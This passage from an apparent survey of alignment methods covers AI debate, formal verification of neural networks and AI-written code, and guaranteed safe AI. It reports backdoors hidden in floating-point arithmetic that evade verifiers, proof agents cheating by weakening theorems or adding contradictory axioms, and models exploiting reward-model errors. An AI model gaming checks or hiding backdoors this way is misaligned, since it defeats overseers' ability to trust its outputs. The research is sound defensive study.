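The method rejects Alice's argument if it is unstable, even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but the method can therefore fail on questions whose answers both debaters know. Mathematical proofs are a clear example because one wrong step can ruin them, and the researchers suggest having a computer check those parts separately. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the theory but wrote that it does not solve her original examples. She had always thought the hard part was accepting good arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, because a judge can easily stay safe by ignoring both.

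Irving added in the same discussion that the two debaters must have similar knowledge. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may know where the flaw is when Bob does not. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing the strategy needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and Bob would have to learn the strategy some other way.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train models this way, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights and questions about long texts. Neither the prover nor the estimator clearly improved. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original one, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50% in the sample debate they published. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, but they acknowledge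 that their models were small and their debates shallow. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it did not include obfuscated arguments.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things developers would need before relying on debate to show that a very powerful system is safe. Irving wrote in 2025 that follow-up experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he and his colleagues hoped to build datasets designed to provoke it. Barnes wanted studies to use well-trained human judges and to count debate as a success only if it produced the right answer very reliably, rather than just beating a baseline.

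## Can formal verification prove that a neural network is safe?

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a system meets a precise specification for every allowed input. Researchers have proved useful facts about small networks that advise aircraft, and about how image classifiers, which are much larger, respond to slight changes in their inputs. Formal verification doesn't yet work for language models, partly because of their size, but more fundamentally because nobody has a precise specification of "harmless" or "honest" to check them against.

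### What a proof adds to testing

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

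Developers had tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances and speeds vary continuously, so a network could still give bad advice in an encounter that falls between two tested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) ruled out violations of some rules. For example, it proved that 42 of the networks never choose "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

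A specification like this sets one condition on the inputs and another on the outputs. The verifier searches for an input that meets the first condition but whose output breaks the second. It may prove that no such input exists, find one (a counterexample), or run out of time. A verifier is sound if every specification it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true specification.

Formal verification comes from software engineering, where programmers usually know what a program is for and have divided it into parts they can check separately. Like a program, a neural network performs completely defined calculations. But training doesn't divide the network into parts with known functions, and for many tasks nobody can write down what the network should do.

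### Why simple bounds become loose

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for each neuron, one layer at a time. Suppose a network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and a first layer of two neurons:

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(1 − x)

Both values lie between 0 and 1, and they always add up to 1. The second layer computes

a′ = ReLU(2a + b − 1)

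b′ = ReLU(a + 2b − 1)

Since a + b = 1, this layer changes nothing: a′ equals a, and b′ equals b. But the interval method remembers only that a and b each lie between 0 and 1. It therefore allows for both being 1 at once, which never happens, and concludes that a′ could be as high as 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. If the network repeats the second layer, the bounds get worse:

| Layer | True range of each neuron | Interval bounds |
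|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 5 |
| 4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 14 |
| 11 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 29,525 |

The bounds are correct but useless. When x rises, 2a rises twice as fast and b falls, so the real effect on a′ is 2 − 1 = 1. The interval method adds the sizes of the two effects without their signs and gets 2 + 1 = 3. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) gives the general rule for very small input ranges. The method adds up the sizes of the effects along every path through the network, but in the real network effects with opposite signs partly cancel.

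This also happens in less artificial networks. According to *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024), the bounds can grow exponentially with depth even in a network without ReLUs. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) calculated that in a random linear network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, the bounds are about 18 times too wide on average.

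### Checking every case

An exact answer is possible because a ReLU has only two states, active (it passes its input on) and inactive (it outputs zero). Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard algorithms can quickly check whether it breaks the rule. In the first two layers of the example, if all four neurons are active, then a′ = 2x + (1 − x) − 1 = x, which cannot exceed 1. Every other combination of states is either impossible or occurs only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

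Each aircraft network has 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of them. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to differ from what the ReLU would produce for its input, then repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. Often it needed to split on only about 10% of the neurons.

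Reluplex took about 11 hours to prove the rules about an aircraft directly ahead. Another rule took 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. Katz and colleagues also tried five general-purpose solvers on eight simpler questions. None of the five answered more than three questions within four hours, while Reluplex answered each question in 93 seconds or less.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, by showing that a network can encode any logic puzzle of a well-known type. Such a puzzle lists conditions like "p or q or not r" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then the expression

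1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. A network can compute one such number for each of n conditions and add them up, so its output reaches n only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible. The proof concerns the hardest cases, though, and the networks people care about may be easier.

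### Combining bounds with search

Newer verifiers combine the two approaches. They bound each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. In the example, this means remembering that b = 1 − x, which is enough to show that a′ = x. If a neuron's input z could lie anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

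αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If the resulting bounds are too loose to prove the rule, the verifier picks a neuron and considers z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. The verifier drops the cases that the new bounds settle and splits the others again. This is called branch and bound.

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) showed how to include each split's condition in the bounds, using adjustable multipliers called β. Any non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the program can keep improving the multipliers without risking a false proof. The program no longer needs a slow linear-programming solver for each case, and a graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

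### What the tools can prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, which builds on Beta-CROWN, won the July 2026 contest. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came a close second.

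| Networks | Weights | Property | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
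| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Progress on the aircraft networks has been impressive, since some of these problems originally took days. The table also shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are the smallest image networks in the table, but they use more complicated operations than the others. Their designers had simplified them to make verification easier, but had also removed the images that a basic method could handle.

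Another tool, ACT, returned a proof for all 200 transformer problems. The test's designers had removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples, so a faulty verifier that approved everything could have scored just as well. ACT's proofs may be correct, but this test can't confirm that they are.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that labelled 84% of small photographs correctly. A verifier could prove that 66% of the photographs would keep their correct label if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A similar network labelled 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove that 35% would keep their correct label under changes of up to 8/255. Widening the first network raised the share of verification problems that took more than 1,000 seconds from 7% to 14%.

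Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open language model whose neurons Tigges and colleagues studied, has 35 billion weights, about 250 times as many as VGG-16 and 460,000 times as many as the larger of the two transformers. The properties to be proved would also be much broader. A typical proof about an image classifier covers tiny changes to one picture, but a proof that a chatbot is safe would have to cover every conversation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, and the model runs again for each token of its answer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores a different approach based on formal language theory, which relates transformers to simpler abstract machines, but it still describes verifying language models as a goal.

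### A proof about a slightly different network

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the usual 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ calculated from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the answer is 1. The order of operations can depend on the processor, the software and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

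Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to hide backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. They added neurons that compute sums like the one above. If the result matches a particular computing environment, the neurons make the network give wrong answers. One of their networks was 98% accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.1% accurate when it handled one at a time. All eight verifiers they tested missed a backdoor that depended on the precision of the arithmetic.

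Someone has to plant such a backdoor on purpose, and rounding will rarely overturn a proof that holds by a wide margin. The problem matters most when a user or regulator doesn't trust whoever supplied the network. Szász and colleagues think a sound verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the hardware and software, for example that the order of operations never changes. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests instead using networks with quantised arithmetic, which avoids these rounding errors.

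Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 contest, the organisers penalised 94 results from the fourth-placed tool because they were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. In the long run, the organisers hope to require proofs that another program can check.

### Giving up certainty to reach larger networks

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works on much larger networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the best-known version in 2019. They add random noise to an image many times and choose the label that the classifier gives most often. Suppose the classifier gives that label with probability p, which is more than half, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then the chosen label cannot change if the image moves by less than

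R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64.

Changing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The label's probability falls most if the cloud moves straight towards a flat boundary, so the proof uses this worst case. A shift of distance d then lowers the probability from Φ(t) to Φ(t − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σt.

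The method treats the network as a black box, so a larger network only makes each run take more computation. Cohen and colleagues used it on ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and certified correct labels for 49% of test images against changes of up to 0.5. The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, not to the original classifier. Researchers must estimate p from samples, so they accept a small chance, typically 0.1%, that the guarantee is wrong. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the certified distance is only about 3.8σ. More noise extends the distance but makes the image harder to recognise.

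For text, Aounon Kumar and others designed a filter in 2023 that checks each prompt for harmful content, along with shortened versions of it. If an attacker adds a few tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter catches the attack whenever it would have caught the request by itself. This guarantee holds for a language model of any size, but it doesn't cover reworded requests.

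### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Knowing how a network works can also reduce the computation a proof needs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The simplest proof of a model's accuracy runs the model on every input, which takes about 17 million runs for four numbers between 0 and 63. If the model works by attending to the largest number and then copying it, a proof can check these two steps separately and compare numbers two at a time. There are only 4,096 pairs.

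A proof built on an explanation has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. This makes the proof a strict test, because a more faithful explanation lets it guarantee a higher accuracy for the network. In a proof, the parts missing from the circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" would have lowered the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for judging an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

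Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model shortens proofs about it, but their models had only one layer and no MLP blocks. The main obstacle was what they call "compounding structureless errors". A trained network contains many small irregularities that no explanation covers. They largely cancel out when the model runs, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all push the answer the wrong way. Interval bounds fail for the same reason. The researchers suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one, but the result would no longer be a proof.

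Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and others applied the method to small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran about three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

### If verification cost nothing

A machine that could instantly verify any property of any network would be very useful to aircraft engineers, because "directly ahead" and "strong right turn" have exact meanings in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. But to check whether a language model is harmless, someone would need a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones in every possible conversation. The closest thing available is another trained network, such as a reward model. The machine could then prove that the language model never writes anything the reward model scores badly. But the proof would not rule out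 harmful answers that the reward model mistakenly scored well, and Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that a language model trained to pass would learn to exploit such mistakes.

Honesty is even harder to specify. A false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it, so the specification would have to define what a model believes in terms of its activations, and researchers still disagree about how to divide activations into meaningful parts.

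The contest's language problems illustrate the difficulty. One set uses questions in which, for example, a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The designers rephrased each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier had to show that a tiny classifier, with 4,000 weights, gives the same label everywhere in the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, so computing power was not an obstacle. But a counterexample might be a list of numbers that no sentence produces, and a good rephrasing might fall outside the box.

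Even a rule about aircraft can be wrong. One of Katz and colleagues' rules required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 broke it. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

Suppose instead that someone had a perfect specification of harmlessness that was easy to apply to any single answer, but verifying a whole network still took a lot of computation. Developers could check each answer before sending it and train models directly on the specification. They would have no proof of how a model would behave on future inputs, but they could still stop every harmful answer. The lack of a specification is therefore the more basic obstacle, and faster verifiers will not remove it.

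A partial specification can still be useful. Proving that a network follows the rule about an aircraft directly ahead excludes one way to crash, even though the rule does not define safe flying. A similar rule for an AI agent might be that it never deletes files outside a certain folder. But here an ordinary program can block the forbidden command whatever the network outputs, and engineers can verify that program instead.

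Proofs about the network itself are more useful where no such barrier is possible, for example in a classifier that screens a language model's inputs. The designers of the language problems suggest using verified models as such filters, and these classifiers can be small enough for today's tools to verify. But someone still has to decide which changes to a sentence preserve its meaning.

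## Did formal verification work better on the code that AI writes?

Formal verification has worked much better on ordinary programs than on neural networks. Software engineers used it to build an operating-system kernel and a compiler that are unusually free of bugs, though each took years of expert work. AI systems can now write many such proofs in minutes. But a proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification, and a program that does so can still do harm. Some researchers want to extend these guarantees to AI systems that act in the physical world, where the guarantees would depend on how well someone can model that world.

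### A kernel and a compiler

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its developers proved that its code always follows a precise description of its intended behaviour, which Klein (2009) calls functional correctness. One consequence is that the kernel never crashes. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, about 27 for each line of C that it covered. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years. Heiser (2009) listed about 460 bugs from the verification, only 160 of them in the C code. The rest were in the design and the specification.

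Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in *seL4* that the proof assumed the hardware, boot code and compiler were correct. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor, so a faulty one can break a correct kernel. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the translated code does what the C code requires.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original C program should. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, put the work at 50,000 lines of proof and code and four person-years.

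Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, translated each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two versions of a program gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had silently produced wrong code.

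In CompCert, six of these silent errors came from a part that the proof did not cover. Two other bugs came from the formal description of one processor, which put no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. These were not silent, because the assembler, which processes the compiler's output, caught the oversized numbers. Yang and colleagues found errors in the optimising part of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. After the main developer had extended the proof to more of the compiler, they tested the new version for about six years of computing time and found no wrong code. This is strong evidence, because the testers were outsiders and their method did not depend on the proof.

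### How a computer checks a program

Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. A specification could require that its result, m, meets two conditions:

1. m ≥ aᵢ for every i
2. m = aᵢ for some i

The program starts with m = a₁, goes through the rest of the list, and replaces m whenever it reaches a larger number. Testing can only try some lists. A proof for all lists needs an invariant, a statement that stays true while the program runs. Here the invariant is that after k numbers, m is at least as large as each of them and equal to one of them. The proof has three steps:

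1. The invariant is true for k = 1, because m = a₁.
2. If it is true for k numbers, it is also true for k + 1. If the next number is no larger than m, then m stays the same and both conditions still hold. If the next number is larger, it becomes m, and it exceeds all the earlier numbers.
3. When k = n, the invariant is the same as the specification.

In a verifier such as Dafny, the programmer writes the specification and the invariant beside the code, and an automatic solver tries to prove each step. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the specification becomes a theorem, and a person or an AI system writes the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic.

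The proof shows only that the program meets the two conditions. If only the first were required, a program that adds up the absolute values of the numbers would pass, and if only the second were required, so would one that always returns the first number. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an even weaker specification for this task, which requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 meets it, even when the list is 5, 3, 7.

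### From 27% to every theorem

"Vericoding" means having a language model write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine models. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 27% in Lean. GPT-5, the best single model in Lean, solved 18%.

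Yao (2026) reused 423 of the Lean tasks in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of them in the original study. Its successor, GPT-5.4, solved 24.6% in nearly the same setup with its reasoning switched off. When Yao let it reason, search Lean's library of theorems and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60% within 10 calls to the model and 95% within 50. The low scores in 2025 were therefore partly due to how researchers had used the models.

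*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete result so far. VeriContest contains 1,007 competitive-programming problems, each with a specification and a working program. In the benchmark's original tests, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 14% of the programs correct on its first attempt. Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the Lean-backed verifier, translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours. Claude could submit each proof up to 40 times, so the two results are not directly comparable. But when the team used the benchmark's own verifier and allowed ten attempts, Claude still solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

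An error in translating a program could have made its proof worthless. The team ran 105 of the translated programs on a total of 19,555 test cases, and every result matched the original program's.

These programs are short, and larger ones are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects with many interdependent parts and asked them to write the code and prove every specification within 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. The specifications it missed often depended on facts about the whole project that it had not discovered. Newer models would probably do better, but *Vero* doesn't report results for them.

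### Proofs of too little

Someone also has to write the specification. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from an English description 92% of the time, but a correct specification only 48% of the time. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

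A verifier's acceptance rate can hide this problem. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system in which a language model writes Dafny code, and ran it on a standard set of programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no condition on their results, so the verifier had checked little more than that they would finish running and avoid certain errors. The earlier system's instructions had not asked for such conditions, so the fault lies in treating the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

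Vempaty's team also built a system that always links the proof to a separate specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, although errors in the tests or the translation could also explain some failures.

A program can also be correct but too slow to use. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. Only six passed the competition's own tests, because 44 exceeded the time limit and two used too much memory. The specifications defined the correct answer but set no limit on running time. The researchers had also translated the programs into Python, which may have slowed them down.

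### What a proof costs now

Serbanuta and colleagues paid a median of $1.20 per proof, and $1,792 for all 1,325. The largest savings are in mathematics, where researchers use the same proof assistants. John D. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to turn a 166-page OpenAI proof into a form that Lean can check. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Cook's estimate rests on a rough assumption of 800 hours per page, but even if it were ten times too high, people would still need 13,280 hours.

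Kevin Buzzard had received £1 million to spend five years putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Claude finished the job in 11 days. That took about six billion output tokens, which would cost $300,000 at the price of a comparable public model.

Nobody has shown a similar reduction in effort on a new system as complicated as seL4. Part of seL4's 25 person-years went into deciding what the kernel should do and designing it so that a proof was possible. Reducing the effort of proof does not remove that work, though it makes it easier to try out a specification and find its mistakes.

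### Why code is easier than a network

Unlike the parts of a trained network, the parts of ordinary code have meanings that people can use in a specification. One rule in Vero's bank example is that a new account starts with a balance of zero. "Account" and "balance" correspond to parts of the code, but nothing in a language model's weights corresponds as clearly to "harmless".

Programs also proceed in discrete steps, so one invariant can cover a loop of any length. In a network, small irregularities from training can add up until the bounds are useless. Code isn't always fully defined, though. The 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, and Yang's team had to avoid all of them to be sure that each test program had one correct result.

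Whoever writes the code can also choose a version that is easy to verify, whereas nobody can simply rewrite the part of a neural network that is hard to verify. In five cases in Vero, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one and proved all 250 specifications. When the agents had to keep the original algorithms, they proved only 201.

For alignment, the most important difference is that nobody has to trust the author of a proof. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to a proof by a mathematician, a careless model or a model that is trying to deceive its developers. The judge in a debate also evaluates arguments from sources that may be untrustworthy, but can be misled by a persuasive one. Serbanuta and colleagues point out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof using only the file, while Verus relies on a solver's result that nobody can recheck outside Verus.

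This works only if whoever writes the proof can't change what the kernel checks. An agent could weaken the theorem, or add an axiom that contradicts the others, which would let it prove anything. Agents do try such tricks. In Vero, graders rejected GPT-5.5's attempts as cheating on 14% of the specifications it failed to prove. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore accepted a proof only if the theorem matched the original character for character and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

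### What a correct program leaves open

A proof about a program does not cover the model that wrote it. A model that writes a flawless email program may still give dangerous advice. The program itself will deliver fraudulent messages as reliably as honest ones, and a criminal could also verify that malware works as intended.

When one model writes both the program and its specification, a person still has to read the specification. A program that finds the largest number in a list can be specified in two lines, but the specification for a large system may be long enough that the reader misses a mistake, as the bugs in seL4's specification show.

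### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a way to go beyond software in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

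For an AI system that balances a power grid, the world model would describe how demand varies and how power lines respond. The specification might require that the chance of overloading a line in any year stays below one in a million. The verifier could then check a plan or a small control program written by the AI system, without proving anything about the large neural network that produced it.

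Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof would apply only to a model of the world. Models of complicated systems such as the human body are approximations, and nobody can fully measure the starting conditions of those systems. Anyone checking a proof about a physical machine also has to inspect the machine, not just the proof file, to confirm that it still matches its description. Dickson did not expect better AI to remove these limits soon.

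The proposal's supporters answer that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for a wider range of events than will occur, as an engineer designs a bridge for more weight than it will carry. Operators can also watch for events that the model rules out, and switch to a simple backup system if one occurs.

This answer is convincing for a power grid, where engineers know roughly how much conditions can vary, but it is much weaker for a chatbot. A cautious model of how people react to text would have to allow for almost any reaction, so no useful reply could be proved safe.

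Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. Its aims included building languages and tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, and training AI systems to use them. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the main phase of the training work (ARIA, 2025). Dalrymple explained that he now expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the necessary abilities. Results in Lean since then have largely supported his expectation about writing proofs, but they provide little evidence about building accurate world models.

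After Dalrymple stopped leading the programme, ARIA moved it towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still mentions power grids, supply chains and clinical trials as areas where such guarantees would be valuable. But the eight new projects announced on the programme's website, with £22 million of funding, concern software and hardware. According to ARIA, their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The projects are meant to test whether AI can help produce proofs for systems in real use, and most can do so without a model of the outside world.

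## What do accounts of borrowing between sciences predict, and does this record fit them?

Philosophers who study borrowing between sciences mostly argue that a method works in a new field if the assumptions behind it hold there too. The record in AI alignment largely fits this account, but influence functions and models of human choice have been useful even where their original assumptions fail. Fashion, funding and other social causes explain which methods researchers tried better than they explain which ones worked.

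### Equations and their assumptions

Towards the end of the First World War, when there was less fishing in the Adriatic, predatory fish became more common. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a pair of equations. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, shows that they follow from four assumptions:

1. By itself, x grows at a rate proportional to its size.
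2. By itself, y shrinks at a rate proportional to its size.
3. The more there is of y, the more slowly x grows.
4. The more there is of x, the more slowly y shrinks.

If the last two effects are also proportional, the equations are

dx/dt = (a − by)x

dy/dt = (kx − c)y

Volterra's x stood for prey and his y for predators, but his assumptions are not specific to fish. Humphreys calls such a piece of mathematics a template. People in another field can use it without knowing any biology, by matching the symbols to anything else that meets the assumptions.

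In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin used equations of the same form as Volterra's to model employment and the share of national income that goes to wages. High employment raises wages, which reduces profits and investment and so lowers employment again. Goodwin had noticed the similarity to Volterra's problem, but he derived his equations from economic assumptions, and their coefficients depend on other economic quantities. He could still use what was already known about how to solve equations of that form.

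Humphreys warns that people are tempted to skip this work when they have a ready-made template. One popular template describes networks in which newcomers link to existing members in proportion to how many links those members already have. Redner tested it in 2005 on over a million citations in a physics journal, and it held for papers with up to 100 citations. Others have assumed that it applies because their network has the overall pattern of links it predicts, but other processes can produce the same pattern.

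If Humphreys is right, researchers can predict whether a borrowed method will work by checking its assumptions one at a time. Proper scoring rules fit this prediction. They assume only that someone can check the outcome, and they made models' stated confidence more accurate. Proofs about code also fit it, because the rules of logic are the same whoever writes the proof.

Influence functions fit less well, because they remain useful for ranking training examples in deep networks, where their assumptions fail. The Bradley-Terry formula is similar, since RLHF works fairly well with it even though raters disagree. Humphreys can partly explain such cases by noting that the same equations can follow from different assumptions, and Bae and colleagues found a second justification of this kind for influence functions. But this makes his account less useful for prediction, because when an assumption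 fails, someone may later find another justification for the method.

### When the justification stays behind

Economists took much of their early mathematics from physics, as Philip Mirowski described in 1989. *Model templates within and between disciplines* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2016) examines a later case of borrowing, the Ising model of magnets. Each atom in the model points up or down and interacts only with its neighbours. Most atoms point the same way only below a critical temperature.

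Real magnets are far more complicated than the model, but physicists can explain why this rarely matters near the critical temperature. They repeatedly replace groups of neighbouring atoms with averages. Materials that approach the same result after many rounds behave alike, even if their atoms differ. This procedure, the renormalization group, justifies using the model for some fluids as well as magnets.

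Physicists also applied the model to people. In one version, each person's view of the economy is positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and the probability of a whole pattern of opinions is proportional to e^−E, where

E = J Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

The sum runs over pairs of neighbours, whose opinions are aᵢ and aⱼ. A pair that agrees adds nothing to E, a neutral person beside an optimist adds J, and an optimist beside a pessimist adds 4J. With J = 1.68, the model reproduces the rises and falls in a monthly opinion survey. Each optimist beside a neutral person then makes a pattern about 5.4 times less likely than if the two had agreed.

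Nobody has a good reason to think the details of people average out as those of atoms do. Some of the physical quantities have no clear social equivalent. Knuuttila and Loettgers conclude that the social models mostly reproduced the herding their makers had assumed. They cite Sobkowicz's criticism that physicists in this field tend to select results that match their expectations. The economist Steven Durlauf is more favourable, and credits the approach with showing how much peers and social networks affect people's decisions.

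Knuuttila and Loettgers think a model spreads from one science to another because it combines manageable mathematics with a general idea, such as neighbours influencing one another. Researchers who borrow the model may not bring over the tools for justifying and testing it. This account suggests that a borrowed method will reveal little new unless researchers also bring over those tools or replace them.

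Sparse coding largely fits this account, because neuroscientists could check it against recordings from real cells, and language models offer no equivalent. However, a sparse autoencoder did lead researchers to a "toxic persona" feature that they had not assumed was there. Personality questionnaires also largely fit, because they were borrowed without the long-term studies that link people's scores to their lives. Causal mediation analysis fits badly. Researchers had better tools for applying it to networks than to patients, but tracing where a network stores facts still gave almost no help with editing them.

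### Shared relations

In *Structure‐Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people understand an analogy by carrying over relations between objects and leaving behind the objects' own attributes. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, pupils infer that electrons go round the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is hot and yellow. Gentner also proposed that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, such as one in which the sun's attraction causes the planets to orbit.

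The theory describes how people interpret analogies, and an easily interpreted analogy can still be false. But it suggests that methods should transfer better when the two fields share a system of relations than when their parts merely look alike. The two methods borrowed from psychometrics fit this prediction well. A chatbot filling in a personality questionnaire looks like a person doing so, but its answers lack the relations found among human answers. Item response theory treats a question as if it were competing with a model, which sounds odd, but the relation between difficulty and success is similar enough for the method to work.

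Debate is the awkward case because it matches the theory of interactive proofs almost part by part, yet its results have been mixed. One reason is that the theorem holds only if the judge makes no mistakes. The judge's reliability is an attribute of a single part, and people tend to ignore such attributes when they draw an analogy.

### When a causal finding carries over

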